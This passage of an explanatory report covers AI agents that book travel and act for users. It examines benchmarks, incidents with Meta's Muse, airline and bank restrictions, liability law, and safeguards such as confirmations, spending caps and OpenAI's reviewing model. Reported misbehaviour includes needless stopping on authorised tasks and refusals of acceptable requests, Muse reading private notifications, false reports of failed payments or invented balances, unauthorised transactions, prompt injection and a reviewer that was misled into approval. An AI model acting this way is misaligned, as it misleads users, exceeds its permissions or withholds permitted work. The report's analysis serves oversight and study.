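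OpenAI's tests of Sol and Astra suggested that newer models may cause fewer side effects. In one such test, run without extra safeguards, the rate of unwanted outcomes was 22.0% for Sol, 2.4% for Astra and 9.5% for a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI selected the tasks, so the comparison between companies needs outside confirmation.

### When the world changes during the task

In most of these tests, nothing happens while the agent is thinking, but in Meta's benchmark *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the clock keeps running. *Gaia2* simulates a phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and taxis. In one scenario, the agent messages the colleagues the user is meeting that day to ask who will order the taxi, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. In another, it arranges to view a property with a friend and must update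 the calendar if the friend proposes a different time.

The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios, and each agent attempted them three times. Software compares every write action with those a correct solution needs. The agent can search without limit, but an extra order or message fails the scenario. This is stricter than checking only whether the requested taxi arrived.

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best average, 42.1%. It succeeded on 79.6% of search scenarios and 69.2% of those that required a long series of write actions, but on none of the time-sensitive ones. More reasoning made it better at most tasks but too slow for time-sensitive ones, where its success rate fell from 5.2% at minimal effort to 2.3% at low effort and 0% at high effort. When the researchers stopped the clock while the model was producing its output, the high-effort version succeeded on 34.4% of the time-sensitive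 scenarios. Slowness therefore explains much of the problem, though about two-thirds of attempts failed even then.

For a booking agent, taking longer to choose might lead to a better hotel, but also to one that is no longer available.

These results are old, so GPT-5's 0% is a poor guide to how current models would do. As of June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no entry later than September 2025. Models have since become faster and more capable. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per *OSWorld 2.0* task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

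### When the agent finds its own tasks

An always-on agent may have to work out what needs doing before it can do it. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with 17 models in a simulated company. The agent receives an employee's email, chats, calendar and files as they stood on a certain day, but no instructions. It first lists the tasks the employee still owes somebody, then carries out the genuine ones by sending messages, editing documents or changing business records. There are 120 such tasks across 94 working days of 44 employees.

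Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.70 out of 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.23. Weak models mainly failed to find the tasks, and Haiku missed about 60 of the 120 in each run. Opus 5.5 missed about six, and most of the credit it lost was for mistakes in carrying out tasks it had found. For example, it shared a document with one person but not with the three outside contacts who also needed it.

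GPT-6.1 Sol missed only about one task per run, the fewest of any model, but finished seventh because it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41% of the tasks it started. Chen and colleagues had authorised every write action in advance, so stopping could only lower its score. Some questions might have been welcome in a real office, such as when two requests on the same day concerned the same customer account. Others were unnecessary, since Opus 5.5 earned full credit in all nine attempts at three tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol stopped every time.

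The agents also listed tasks that nobody needed them to do. Of 1,663 such tasks, 60% were requests that somebody had already answered and 28% were addressed to a colleague. An agent with access to a traveller's inbox could similarly book a trip that is already booked, or buy a ticket that somebody else had agreed to arrange.

The scores don't reflect the damage that false tasks could do, because the agents carried out only the tasks that matched a genuine one. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it treated 68 closed requests per run as still open. Someone choosing an always-on agent should therefore check how many false tasks it lists as well as its overall score.

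Chen and colleagues ran each model three times but report averages, not how many tasks a model completed every time. CoworkerBench, the other simulated office, does report that figure.

### How the tests compare

The percentages below measure different things, so a higher one doesn't mean that the agent is closer to being ready for unsupervised use.

| Test | What the agent acts on | Are runs repeated? | Are harmful side effects graded? | Latest result |
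|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | A desktop computer | Rarely; the top scores come from one run | No | 90.2% for a full system, 86.0% for a model alone (August 2026) |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | The OSWorld tasks | Yes, three or ten times | No | About 36% solved ten times out of ten (April 2026) |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | A desktop computer and 31 copied websites | No score for repeated success | On some tasks, separately from the score | 41.7% fully completed, on modified tasks |
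| Gaia2 (Froger and colleagues) | Twelve simulated phone apps | Yes, three times, then averaged | Partly; any extra write action fails the scenario | 42.1% (September 2025) |
| AutoBuddy (Chen and colleagues) | Simulated office apps and business records | Yes, three times, then averaged | Partly; changes to unrelated business records count, but agents never act on false tasks | 0.70 out of 1 (November 2026) |

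None of these tests involves a real purchase or centres on planning a whole trip. An agent could make every booking correctly and still book a flight that lands after the hotel's reception closes.

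## What has happened since such agents reached the public?

People have downloaded Meta's agent Muse more than 10 million times since September 2026, but the public evidence about how well agents perform in real use is still mostly individual incidents. Few published figures are detailed enough to calculate an error rate. Some of the businesses that agents deal with have begun to keep them out.

### What Meta's employees reported

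The most detailed account is *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal Meta posts for Reuters about things Muse had done that nobody wanted. Many came from a group where employees flag problems to the team that builds the agent.

Some employees received messages that seemed meant for other people. Muse wrote to them about a childcare request they had not made, career advice they had not sought and orders they had not placed. One employee used it to check the weather and tides for fishing. In early November, it also told him that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sending him someone else's details.

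Another employee, who had Muse on her personal phone, received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She did not remember letting Muse read other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called these "isolated incidents". He said that Muse can use other apps only with permissions people explicitly grant, and that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations (information the model had made up), which Meta had already addressed. Meta also told TechCrunch that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public and often try features not available elsewhere, according to Сизов (2026), in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*. Some of the faults may therefore never have reached customers.

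### How an agent can read encrypted messages

The Signal case is stronger evidence than the others because Reuters reproduced the access with help from staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society.

Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's device can decrypt it. But that device then displays the text, often in a notification as well as in the app. An agent that has access to notifications or the screen can read the message without breaking the encryption.

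Testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with accessibility settings, which Apple provides to help people with disabilities. In both cases, Muse bypassed Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps, and used permissions it had received during setup.

The testers asked for the messages, but the employee had not. Their test confirms that Muse could reach the messages, but it doesn't show how often Muse reads them unprompted.

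Roberts's statement about permissions can be true even if the employee's complaint is justified. Permission to read notifications covers the text of notifications from every app, and a user who taps "allow" may be thinking only of Muse's own alerts. In the same week as the Reuters report, Apple changed its operating system to give users more control over how agents use their data. A columnist for Inc. Magazine had accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac.

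### Leaked or invented?

Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to other customers or Muse had made them up, and the two problems would need different fixes.

If Muse mixed up two accounts, the fault probably lies in the software that keeps users' data apart, and a better model might not fix it. Meta says each agent runs on its own virtual machine, which should prevent this. If Muse invented the balances, it did not expose anyone's account, but users have less reason to trust its reports about their money or orders. A message about an order that nobody placed would then be another false report, like the one about the supposedly failed hotel payment.

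A bank could settle the question by looking for accounts with those balances on that day, but the employee who received the message could not. The owner of a real account would probably not find out either, because the message went to someone else.

### What incident reports can show

A single double booking proves that an agent can book twice, and an incident that others can reproduce may also reveal the cause. Neither shows how often the error happens, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. The number of reports depends on four quantities:

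**reports = number of tasks × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported**

As an invented example, suppose 25 reports come from 100,000 tasks.

| Share of errors that somebody notices and reports | Errors that occurred | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.025% |
| 1 in 10 | 250 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | 2.5% |

The same 25 reports could mean one error in 4,000 tasks or one in 40, depending on how many tasks the agents completed. If they had completed a million tasks instead, every rate in the table would be a tenth as high.

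The reports that do appear are also a skewed sample. People are more likely to report a stranger at the door or a second hotel bill than a room that cost €15 too much, which they may not notice. Reports can become more frequent even as an agent improves, because more people are using it. Muse had a far wider release than OpenAI's dots, so more complaints about Muse would not show that it is less reliable.

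Assessing Meta's description of the incidents as isolated also requires knowing how often people used the agent. The company has disclosed that around a quarter of the people who set up a Muse account return to it each day. This suggests that many find it useful, but people can keep using an agent whose errors they haven't noticed.

Meta could estimate an error rate by drawing a random sample of completed tasks and comparing each one with the user's request and with outside records, such as the hotel's booking and the card statement. The sample would have to be large and include tasks that nobody complained about.

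### Figures with a denominator

Anthropic's study classified nearly a million tool calls by what they did and found that 0.8% were irreversible. This figure measures how often agents had a chance to make a lasting mistake, not how often they made one, since an irreversible call can be exactly what the user wanted.

Expedia receives limited traffic from outside AI agents, though the travellers they send are often close to buying, according to PYMNTS's *Expedia Says Travelers Plan With AI Agents but Book Direct* (2026). People have used those agents less for booking than for planning. Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, said that agents are strongest at helping people discover options and that travellers still prefer to book with brands they trust. PhocusWire's *United Airlines News* uses the phrase "Big prospects, few bookings" to summarise what several travel executives said about personal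 assistants that quarter.

These executives have an interest in saying that customers prefer their companies' sites. But their remarks are consistent with the August estimate that AI tools accounted for less than 1% of nights booked. They are also consistent with Booking.com research, reported in Phocuswright's *Travel Leaders in Europe Debate AI’s Impact*, in which only about 6% of respondents trusted AI to make decisions.

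Agents could be good at booking travel and still make few bookings, because most travellers may never ask them to. Their completion rate would be the number of correct bookings divided by the number users requested.

A voice agent at Vrbo, Expedia's holiday rental business, resolved more than 15% of incoming contacts in two months. That percentage is of all contacts, including any the agent never handled, so its success rate on the calls it took could be much higher. But a call that the company counts as resolved may leave the customer with the wrong answer.

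Expedia also found that travellers who used its agent for activities were twice as likely to book an activity within seven days. Some of them probably used the agent because they had already decided to book something.

### Banks find agents in customers' accounts

In October 2026, major US banks said they were detecting outside agents in their customers' online accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* cites an investigation by Axios, whose reporter Madison Mills said that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password. This breaks the banks' terms of service, because the banks have not vetted the agents. Paul reports that some banks and retailers have responded by blocking the agents.

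An agent that needs a bank login only to summarise a customer's spending may also be able to use it to send money or change the address on the account. The agent's login can also look like a thief's to the bank, because it comes from software on an unfamiliar computer. If the bank starts ignoring such logins, it may miss a real theft.

Blocking agents also deprives customers of useful help. An agent could warn a customer about an overdraft, find a forgotten subscription or move savings to an account that pays more interest. Moving savings would cost the customer's current bank money, so banks have a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep agents out. They could address much of the security concern by giving agents a separate login with read-only access. For purchases, an agent may not need the bank login at all, since Muse can already pay with a single-use card number.

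### United Airlines bans outside agents

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines became the first US airline to ban outside AI agents from booking, according to *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026). Its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket, now prohibits using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else from the airline.

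Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes the airline's definition of an AI agent. It covers AI assistants and browsers with AI features, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A traveller who books with one therefore breaks the rule even if they check every detail and approve the payment. The definition also includes searching for flights, so the ban could affect tools that help people find seats they can buy with air miles.

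United has reserved the right to cancel reservations that break the rule, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). A user could therefore lose their seat even if the agent booked the right flight at the right price.

The airline gives three reasons:

- Travellers who share their login with an outside agent may expose sensitive information.
- Agents may make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend air miles.
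- Some actions may break federal rules. At check-in, for example, passengers must confirm in person that their bags contain no banned items, such as explosives.

The check-in rule is a good reason to stop agents from checking passengers in, but not to ban them from searching for flights or buying tickets. Unintended purchases are a real risk, since the best agents still fail about one in five simulated airline tasks, but the ban also covers agents that fill in the form and leave the payment to the passenger. Agents can buy many tickets without logging in to a passenger's airline account, and where a login is needed, an airline could offer a connection that never reveals the password.

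Commercial reasons help explain the ban's breadth. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, doesn't want a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt makes the same point in a CBS News report quoted in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), and adds that flight searches cost airlines money. A person might compare five flights, while an agent can run hundreds of searches for one trip, or repeat a search every hour in case the price falls.

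Travellers lose some choice as a result. They have long relied on travel agencies and assistants to book for them, and an outside AI agent can also compare United's fares with those of other airlines, which United has little reason to offer in its own app. United is extending its restrictions to agencies and to sites that combine many airlines' fares, so an agent can't avoid the ban by booking through one of these. The restrictions apply to "unauthorized" agents, so United can approve some and influence which agents its customers use.

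It is unclear how well United can enforce the rule. An agent that works through the user's own browser can be hard to distinguish from the user, as Amazon found with Perplexity's Comet. The appeals court's ruling on unauthorised access in that case doesn't settle whether United's clause is valid, because the clause is part of a contract with the passenger.

Other travel companies are also opening their services to outside agents. Expedia has announced a connection to Muse. The day after United's announcement, PhocusWire reported that the travel software company Travelport and its partners had completed a live flight purchase with AI, using airlines' existing ticket sales and payment systems.

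### Agents that belong to the seller

United's objections apply much less to agents that the seller runs or approves, such as Lola, which Booking Holdings backs. The table compares these agents with those that travellers bring themselves.

| | Traveller's own agent, such as Muse | Agent run or backed by a seller, such as Lola |
|---|---|---|
| Which offers can it book? | Those of any supplier that lets it in | Those that the seller or its partners offer |
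| Can it check whether a booking exists? | Often only through a website or the user's inbox | Usually in the booking system itself |
| Can the supplier block it? | Yes, if it can recognise the agent | It has little reason to |
| Whose interests may influence its choice? | The user's and the developer's | The user's and the seller's |
| Who answers for wrong information? | The developer's terms may put this on the user | Probably the seller |

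Direct access to the booking system should make some errors rarer, such as duplicate bookings after a lost reply. But a seller's agent may recommend the hotel that pays the highest commission. A traveller could compare prices with an outside agent and then book through the seller's agent, which seems to be roughly what Expedia's customers already do without a second agent.

### Who pays for a wrong booking in the United States?

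If a user's own agent books the wrong weekend, the user will probably have to pay unless the room can still be cancelled. The hotel has received a valid booking and has no reason to suspect a mistake. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, adds that software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The official commentary on that act treats the software as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results.

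The same act lets people avoid the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. This could help a traveller who types the wrong date into a seller's agent, but the rule fits poorly when the traveller's own agent makes the mistake.

Card protections may not help either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. A charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Someone who gives an agent a card to book a hotel has probably authorised it to pay, even if it picks the wrong hotel. The user has a stronger claim if they asked only for a list of hotels but the agent paid for one.

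A federal rule called Regulation E limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers out of a bank account. The rule excludes transfers by someone the customer gave access to the account, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. If the exclusion covers AI agents, a customer who has shared a login with one could lose whatever it transfers before they notify the bank.

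When banks call an agent's activity "unauthorised", they often mean that they haven't approved the agent, but under Regulation E the term depends on whether the customer gave permission. A bank can't raise the customer's liability above the regulation's limits just because the customer was careless or broke its terms of service, so the outcome is likely to depend on whether the exclusion applies.

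US rules add a safeguard for flights booked directly with an airline at least a week before departure. The airline must let customers either cancel without penalty within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without paying. A user who reads the confirmation email the same evening can therefore undo many of an agent's mistakes for free.

The user could also try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but Meta's terms hold users responsible for what Muse does. This weakens one of the reasons Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has given for dismissing calls for industry-wide safety standards, which is that companies already want to avoid legal risk. If the terms hold up in court, users will bear much of the cost of a wrong booking and Meta will have less reason to fear a lawsuit, though it would still risk losing customers.

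### Who pays in the United Kingdom?

UK contract law starts from a similar position. Courts generally judge an agreement by how it would appear to a reasonable person in the other party's position, and a hotel will take a complete booking as genuine. Consumers can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but this right does not cover hotel rooms for specific dates.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment the customer did not consent to. The bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that somebody used the right password is not always enough. But the customer can lose this protection by failing to keep security details safe, deliberately or through gross negligence. Sharing a password with an unapproved agent is therefore riskier in this respect than in the United States, where carelessness alone does not increase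 the customer's liability.

If a purchase costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000, people who pay by credit card can also usually hold the card company liable, along with the seller, for the seller's breach of contract or false statement. This helps a traveller whose hotel refuses to honour a booking, but not one whose AI agent booked the wrong room through no fault of the hotel.

UK law may give users a stronger claim against the developer. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and doesn't let them exclude this duty in their terms. A user who pays for an agent could therefore have a claim even if the terms made users responsible for everything it did. The user would have to show that the developer had been careless, and one wrong booking would not prove that. Users of free agents have a less certain claim, because the act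 mostly protects people who have paid.

### What courts have yet to decide

Most of these rules were written before agents could choose and buy a hotel room from a one-sentence request. The 1999 commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act anticipated programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the Act's definition of "electronic agent" when such programs arrived. The table applies the existing rules to some likely disputes.

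| What happened | Who probably pays first? | What is uncertain? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's agent books the wrong date | The user | Whether the developer failed to take reasonable care |
| The agent spends more than the user allowed | The user, unless the seller or card company agrees to a refund | Whether access to a card implies authority to exceed a budget |
| The agent makes two bookings for one stay | The user, unless the hotel cancels one | Whether the hotel should have recognised a duplicate |
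| A seller's agent misstates the cancellation terms | The seller, if a court follows *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Whether the seller can avoid this through a warning |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a criminal | Depends on the type of payment and the bank's decision | Whether the customer authorised the payment |

In the last case, the user gave the agent access, but a criminal determined how the agent used it. US banking regulators have treated transfers as unauthorised when a criminal tricks customers into revealing their login details and then uses those details. With prompt injection, the criminal deceives the agent instead of the customer and never obtains the login. A bank could argue that the agent acted with the customer's permission, while the customer could reply that this permission did not cover paying thieves.

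In all of these disputes, the user needs evidence of what they asked for and what they approved. The hotel's records contain only what it received. The rest of the evidence is in the agent's logs, which the developer usually holds.

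## How far do confirmations, limits and undo options help?

A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks for one, the screen shows the error, and the user reads it. Spending caps, narrow permissions and refundable bookings depend less on the user's attention, but they mostly limit the damage from a wrong booking rather than prevent it.

### How often agents ask before acting

In two of the more serious errors from OpenAI's test of Operator on everyday tasks, the model wrongly removed the labels from many emails at once. OpenAI wanted the model to ask the user before finalising a write action, so that the user could catch such errors.

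To test this, OpenAI gave the finished model 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action and measured how often it asked for confirmation when it should have. OpenAI repeated the test in May 2025 for a version of Operator that used the newer o3 model (OpenAI, 2025) and published a similar measurement for ChatGPT agent in July.

| Agent | Asked when it should have, all categories | Financial transactions only |
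|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o (January 2025) | 92% | – |
| Operator with o3 (May 2025) | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 100.0% |

The differences in the middle column mean little. The July report gives lower figures for the two versions of Operator (90.8% and 92.1%) than OpenAI's own earlier reports do. OpenAI also considers the 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly recorded many failures. ChatGPT agent also asked for confirmation before every change to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

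The perfect scores for payments may be based on few tasks. If the 607 tasks were spread evenly, each category had about 30. An agent that fails to ask almost 10% of the time could still pass all 30.

OpenAI's 2026 tests are harder. In the realistic software described earlier, GPT-6 Astra made an unauthorised transaction 4.3% of the time, even with a written policy on when to ask.

The 2025 scores also ignore unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

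OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, which seems optimistic. If the model asks for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should, and the risk is the same in each, a 90% reduction would require users to catch 98% of the mistakes they are asked to confirm. The programmers in the experiment described earlier caught only 39%. At that rate, confirmations would prevent about 36% of the harm (0.92 × 0.39). A wrong recipient is easier to spot than a flaw in program code, so the real figure is probably between 36% and 90%.

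Whether the agent asks for approval before paying also depends on how it books. With a programming interface, the harness can recognise a payment call and hold it until the user approves, whatever the model does. On a website, the harness receives only an instruction to click at a certain point, so the model usually has to recognise that the click pays for the booking.

### What a useful confirmation displays

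In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator selects all the emails with a certain label and asks whether to go ahead and delete them. The user can look at the browser, but the question doesn't include the number of emails or name any of them. A user who answers yes has agreed to the plan but may not have checked which emails the agent selected.

For the Lisbon booking, a confirmation could put the facts that matter on one screen. The details here are invented.

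| What the screen shows | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| The hotel's name, with its position on a map | The wrong hotel, or one far from the centre |
| Friday 12 to Sunday 14 March 2027, two nights | The wrong weekend |
| Both guests' names as the hotel will receive them | A nickname, or the wrong companion |
| €284 in total, including taxes (your limit: €300) | A price that rose after the search |
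| Free cancellation until 18:00 on 10 March | A lost condition |
| "Quiet": two recent reviews mention street noise | A preference that the agent could not meet |
| Other bookings found for these dates: none | A room the user already has |

Including weekdays in a confirmation message helps because many people know they are leaving on a Friday but not that Friday is the 12th. Repeating the user's spending limit beside the price means they don't have to remember what they asked for.

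These details should come from the hotel's payment page or booking system, not from the agent's account of what it did. Otherwise, an agent that misread the calendar would show the dates it meant to select. The pizza order described earlier went wrong this way.

### Why it would not have stopped the second room

Such a screen would probably not have helped the reporter who ended up with two reservations in Santa Monica. Before the second booking, it would have shown the correct hotel, nights and price. The mistaken belief that the first payment had failed came from Muse, and the last line of the screen would probably have repeated it, since an agent working from a false error message has no earlier booking to list.

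The screen would have helped only if the harness had first checked what happened to the earlier payment, and had shown a warning if it could not find out.

### When people approve without reading

Frequent confirmations can become ineffective because people stop reading them. OpenAI found signs of this among its staff using Codex, its coding agent. By default, Codex can edit files in a chosen folder and run commands inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. It needs approval for anything else, including harmless internet requests.

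*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users get around confirmations and limits. Some switch to a mode with no enforced limits, and others write rules that approve whole classes of command in advance. A sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Users also approve commands without fully understanding them, because they are tired of reviewing or lack the expertise.

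Users can easily fall into the habit of approving requests without reading them. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI, 720 would have needed the user's approval, and a reviewing model flagged only seven of those as objectionable. By that model's standard, a user who approved all 720 unread would have been right 99% of the time.

This evidence concerns programmers, and OpenAI published it while introducing a replacement for the prompts. It also doesn't show whether people read later prompts less carefully than earlier ones. The experiments described earlier suggest that people miss many errors even when they review only a few results, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough to make them careful.

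Defenders of confirmations reply that agents should ask rarely, only before actions that cannot be undone, and show the facts that matter. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before those calls might ask 80 times in 10,000 actions instead of 720, although the two figures come from different software. OpenAI similarly aims, in its own use of Codex, to let developers "move quickly on low-risk actions" while making riskier ones explicit.

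For the hotel, this could mean asking once, just before payment, rather than during the search. But a rule based only on reversibility might have let Muse arrange Matt Robb's pickup without asking, since a seller can usually cancel an appointment. The harm came from the buyer making the trip and learning the address. An agent should therefore also ask before it makes a commitment to another person or gives them private information.

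### Supervised use on sensitive sites

OpenAI required closer supervision on some websites through a feature called watch mode. When Operator was using an email service, it paused if the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent applied watch mode for the rest of a task once its visual browser was logged in to a sensitive account, such as email or banking.

A user who is watching can catch errors that no confirmation covers, such as the agent opening the wrong message or typing a private detail into a form. But the software can only detect whether the page is open and the user is active, not whether the user is paying attention. Watch mode also prevents an agent from working while the user is away, so it doesn't suit always-on agents.

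OpenAI's dots have a less demanding version. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a new activity view lets the user monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background work. The view helps only if the user opens it in time. Such a stop button might have saved some of Summer Yue's emails if it halted the agent's commands directly instead of adding another message to the conversation.

### Spending caps and narrow permissions

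A €300 spending cap would stop an agent from paying for two nights at €190 each, even if the model had failed to account for the budget. It would still allow a two-night booking for the wrong weekend at €140 a night.

A spending cap works best if the card company enforces it. At the Marriott, the card company would have had a record of the first charge even though Muse reported a failure, so it would have declined a second charge on a card limited to the price of one stay. This would not necessarily have prevented a second reservation, because many hotels charge guests only on arrival. A single-use card number, which Muse can already use, has the same weakness, and it also fails if the agent can request a new number for each attempt.

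Permissions limit what an agent can do, just as caps limit its spending, and they still apply if the agent loses an instruction, as Yue's did. They help less if users grant more than they realise, as with Muse's access to phone notifications.

Training a model to refuse a task is a weaker limit than withholding the tool it would need. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and certain other high-stakes tasks, and it refused them in 94% of test cases. On a later test that covered tasks such as transferring money between accounts, ChatGPT agent refused 89% and the o3 version of Operator refused 98%. An agent with no access to the bank account can't make the transfer, even if instructions on a malicious web page lead it to try.

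Agents also refuse some legitimate requests. In OpenAI's test of how agents handle harmful requests, the first version of Operator refused 30% of the acceptable requests, and the o3 version refused 13%.

### Drafts, delays and refundable bookings

An agent can leave an email as a draft, or schedule it to go out in ten minutes unless the user objects. If the user is too busy to check, the draft stays unsent and a colleague may wait all day for a reply, whereas the scheduled email goes out with any mistakes it contains.

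Delays therefore suit messages in which an error would be minor and easy to correct, such as a reply accepting a meeting. Drafts are better for anything that contains private information or makes an offer. Neither helps if the user lacks the information to spot the error. Drafts are less practical for bookings because the price can rise, or someone else can take the last room, while the agent waits for approval.

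Refundable bookings give the user time to find mistakes after payment, including some that no confirmation would reveal, but refundable rates often cost more. In the earlier invented example, the expected loss is $8 per booking if nobody checks. Free cancellation is therefore worth at most $8 as protection against the agent's mistakes, and only $4 if the user notices half of them before the deadline. A traveller whose plans may change has a separate reason to pay more.

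### A second model that checks each action

A second model can answer some of the questions that would otherwise interrupt the user. OpenAI released such a system for Codex in April 2026 under the name Auto-review:

1. Codex needs to do something outside its sandbox and requests permission.
2. A separate model considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses the request.
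3. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex looks for a safer method. After repeated refusals, the harness stops the run.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, explains that the limits on files and internet access stay the same. Only the reviewer changes.

In the sample of 10,000 actions, the second model refused seven of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer separately:

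| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Invented cases of overstepping, such as unintended data transfers | Refused 90.3% |
| Invented prompt injections that try to run code, steal secrets or upload data | Refused 99.3% |

The remaining 0.9% in the first row could be needless refusals or mistakes that the users missed. The last figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletions and tampering with data, though OpenAI judged that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, and stronger models did better in OpenAI's tests.

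The reviewer let through about one in ten of the invented cases of overstepping. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It never checks what Codex does inside the sandbox, and OpenAI warns users not to treat the system as a guarantee of security.

A second model that reviews bookings could easily check a €190 room against a €150 limit. It would be less likely to stop a double booking, because it would probably read the same false error message as the first model. It could also repeat the first model's mistake about who is allowed to decide, as the models that reviewed the offer to the advertiser did.

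### How dots and Muse combine these safeguards

Users give dots goals and define what the dots may do on their own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two layers of control over actions. Users set their preferences in Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. A rule can cover a decision the user has foreseen, such as never giving out a home address. The check may catch an action that no rule mentions or that breaks a rule the dot has overlooked.

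Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) explains that when a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it reads the user's connected apps with read-only tools. Reynar repeats OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. The approval matters because always-on agents often list tasks that somebody has already dealt with, and the tester would probably know if the publication had already paid.

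Purchases need the user's approval too. On 2 December, OpenAI began offering Wallet, its feature for buying things within ChatGPT, to Plus subscribers in the United States. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager.

Muse has similar safeguards, including approval before purchases and a separate permission for sending email. But purchase approval doesn't cover messages to buyers, and Robb set a rule about pickups only after a pickup had gone wrong. Rules that users have to think of themselves offer little protection against mistakes they don't expect.

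### Time and convenience against harm avoided

One confirmation before payment is easily worth the interruption. If it takes 30 seconds and the user values their time at $20 an hour, it costs about 17 cents. If 2% of bookings contain an error and each error costs $400, a user who catches only 39% of mistakes, as the programmers did, avoids about $3.12 of expected loss per booking.

If the agent also asked before each of 19 searches and form pages, the 20 confirmations would cost $3.33, slightly more than they would save. That assumes the extra questions prevent no mistakes and the user reads the last confirmation as carefully as the first. For a restaurant table, where a mistake costs $20, a single confirmation saves only about 16 cents, roughly what it costs, so the agent could book the table and tell the user afterwards.

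A reviewing model saves more time when an agent performs thousands of actions. At ten seconds each, 720 approvals would take a person two hours, while the three questions that remained under Auto-review would take half a minute. But the reviewer will miss some harmful actions. That risk may be acceptable for edits to a file with a backup, but payments are rare enough, and mistakes in them costly enough, that it makes sense for the user to check them too.
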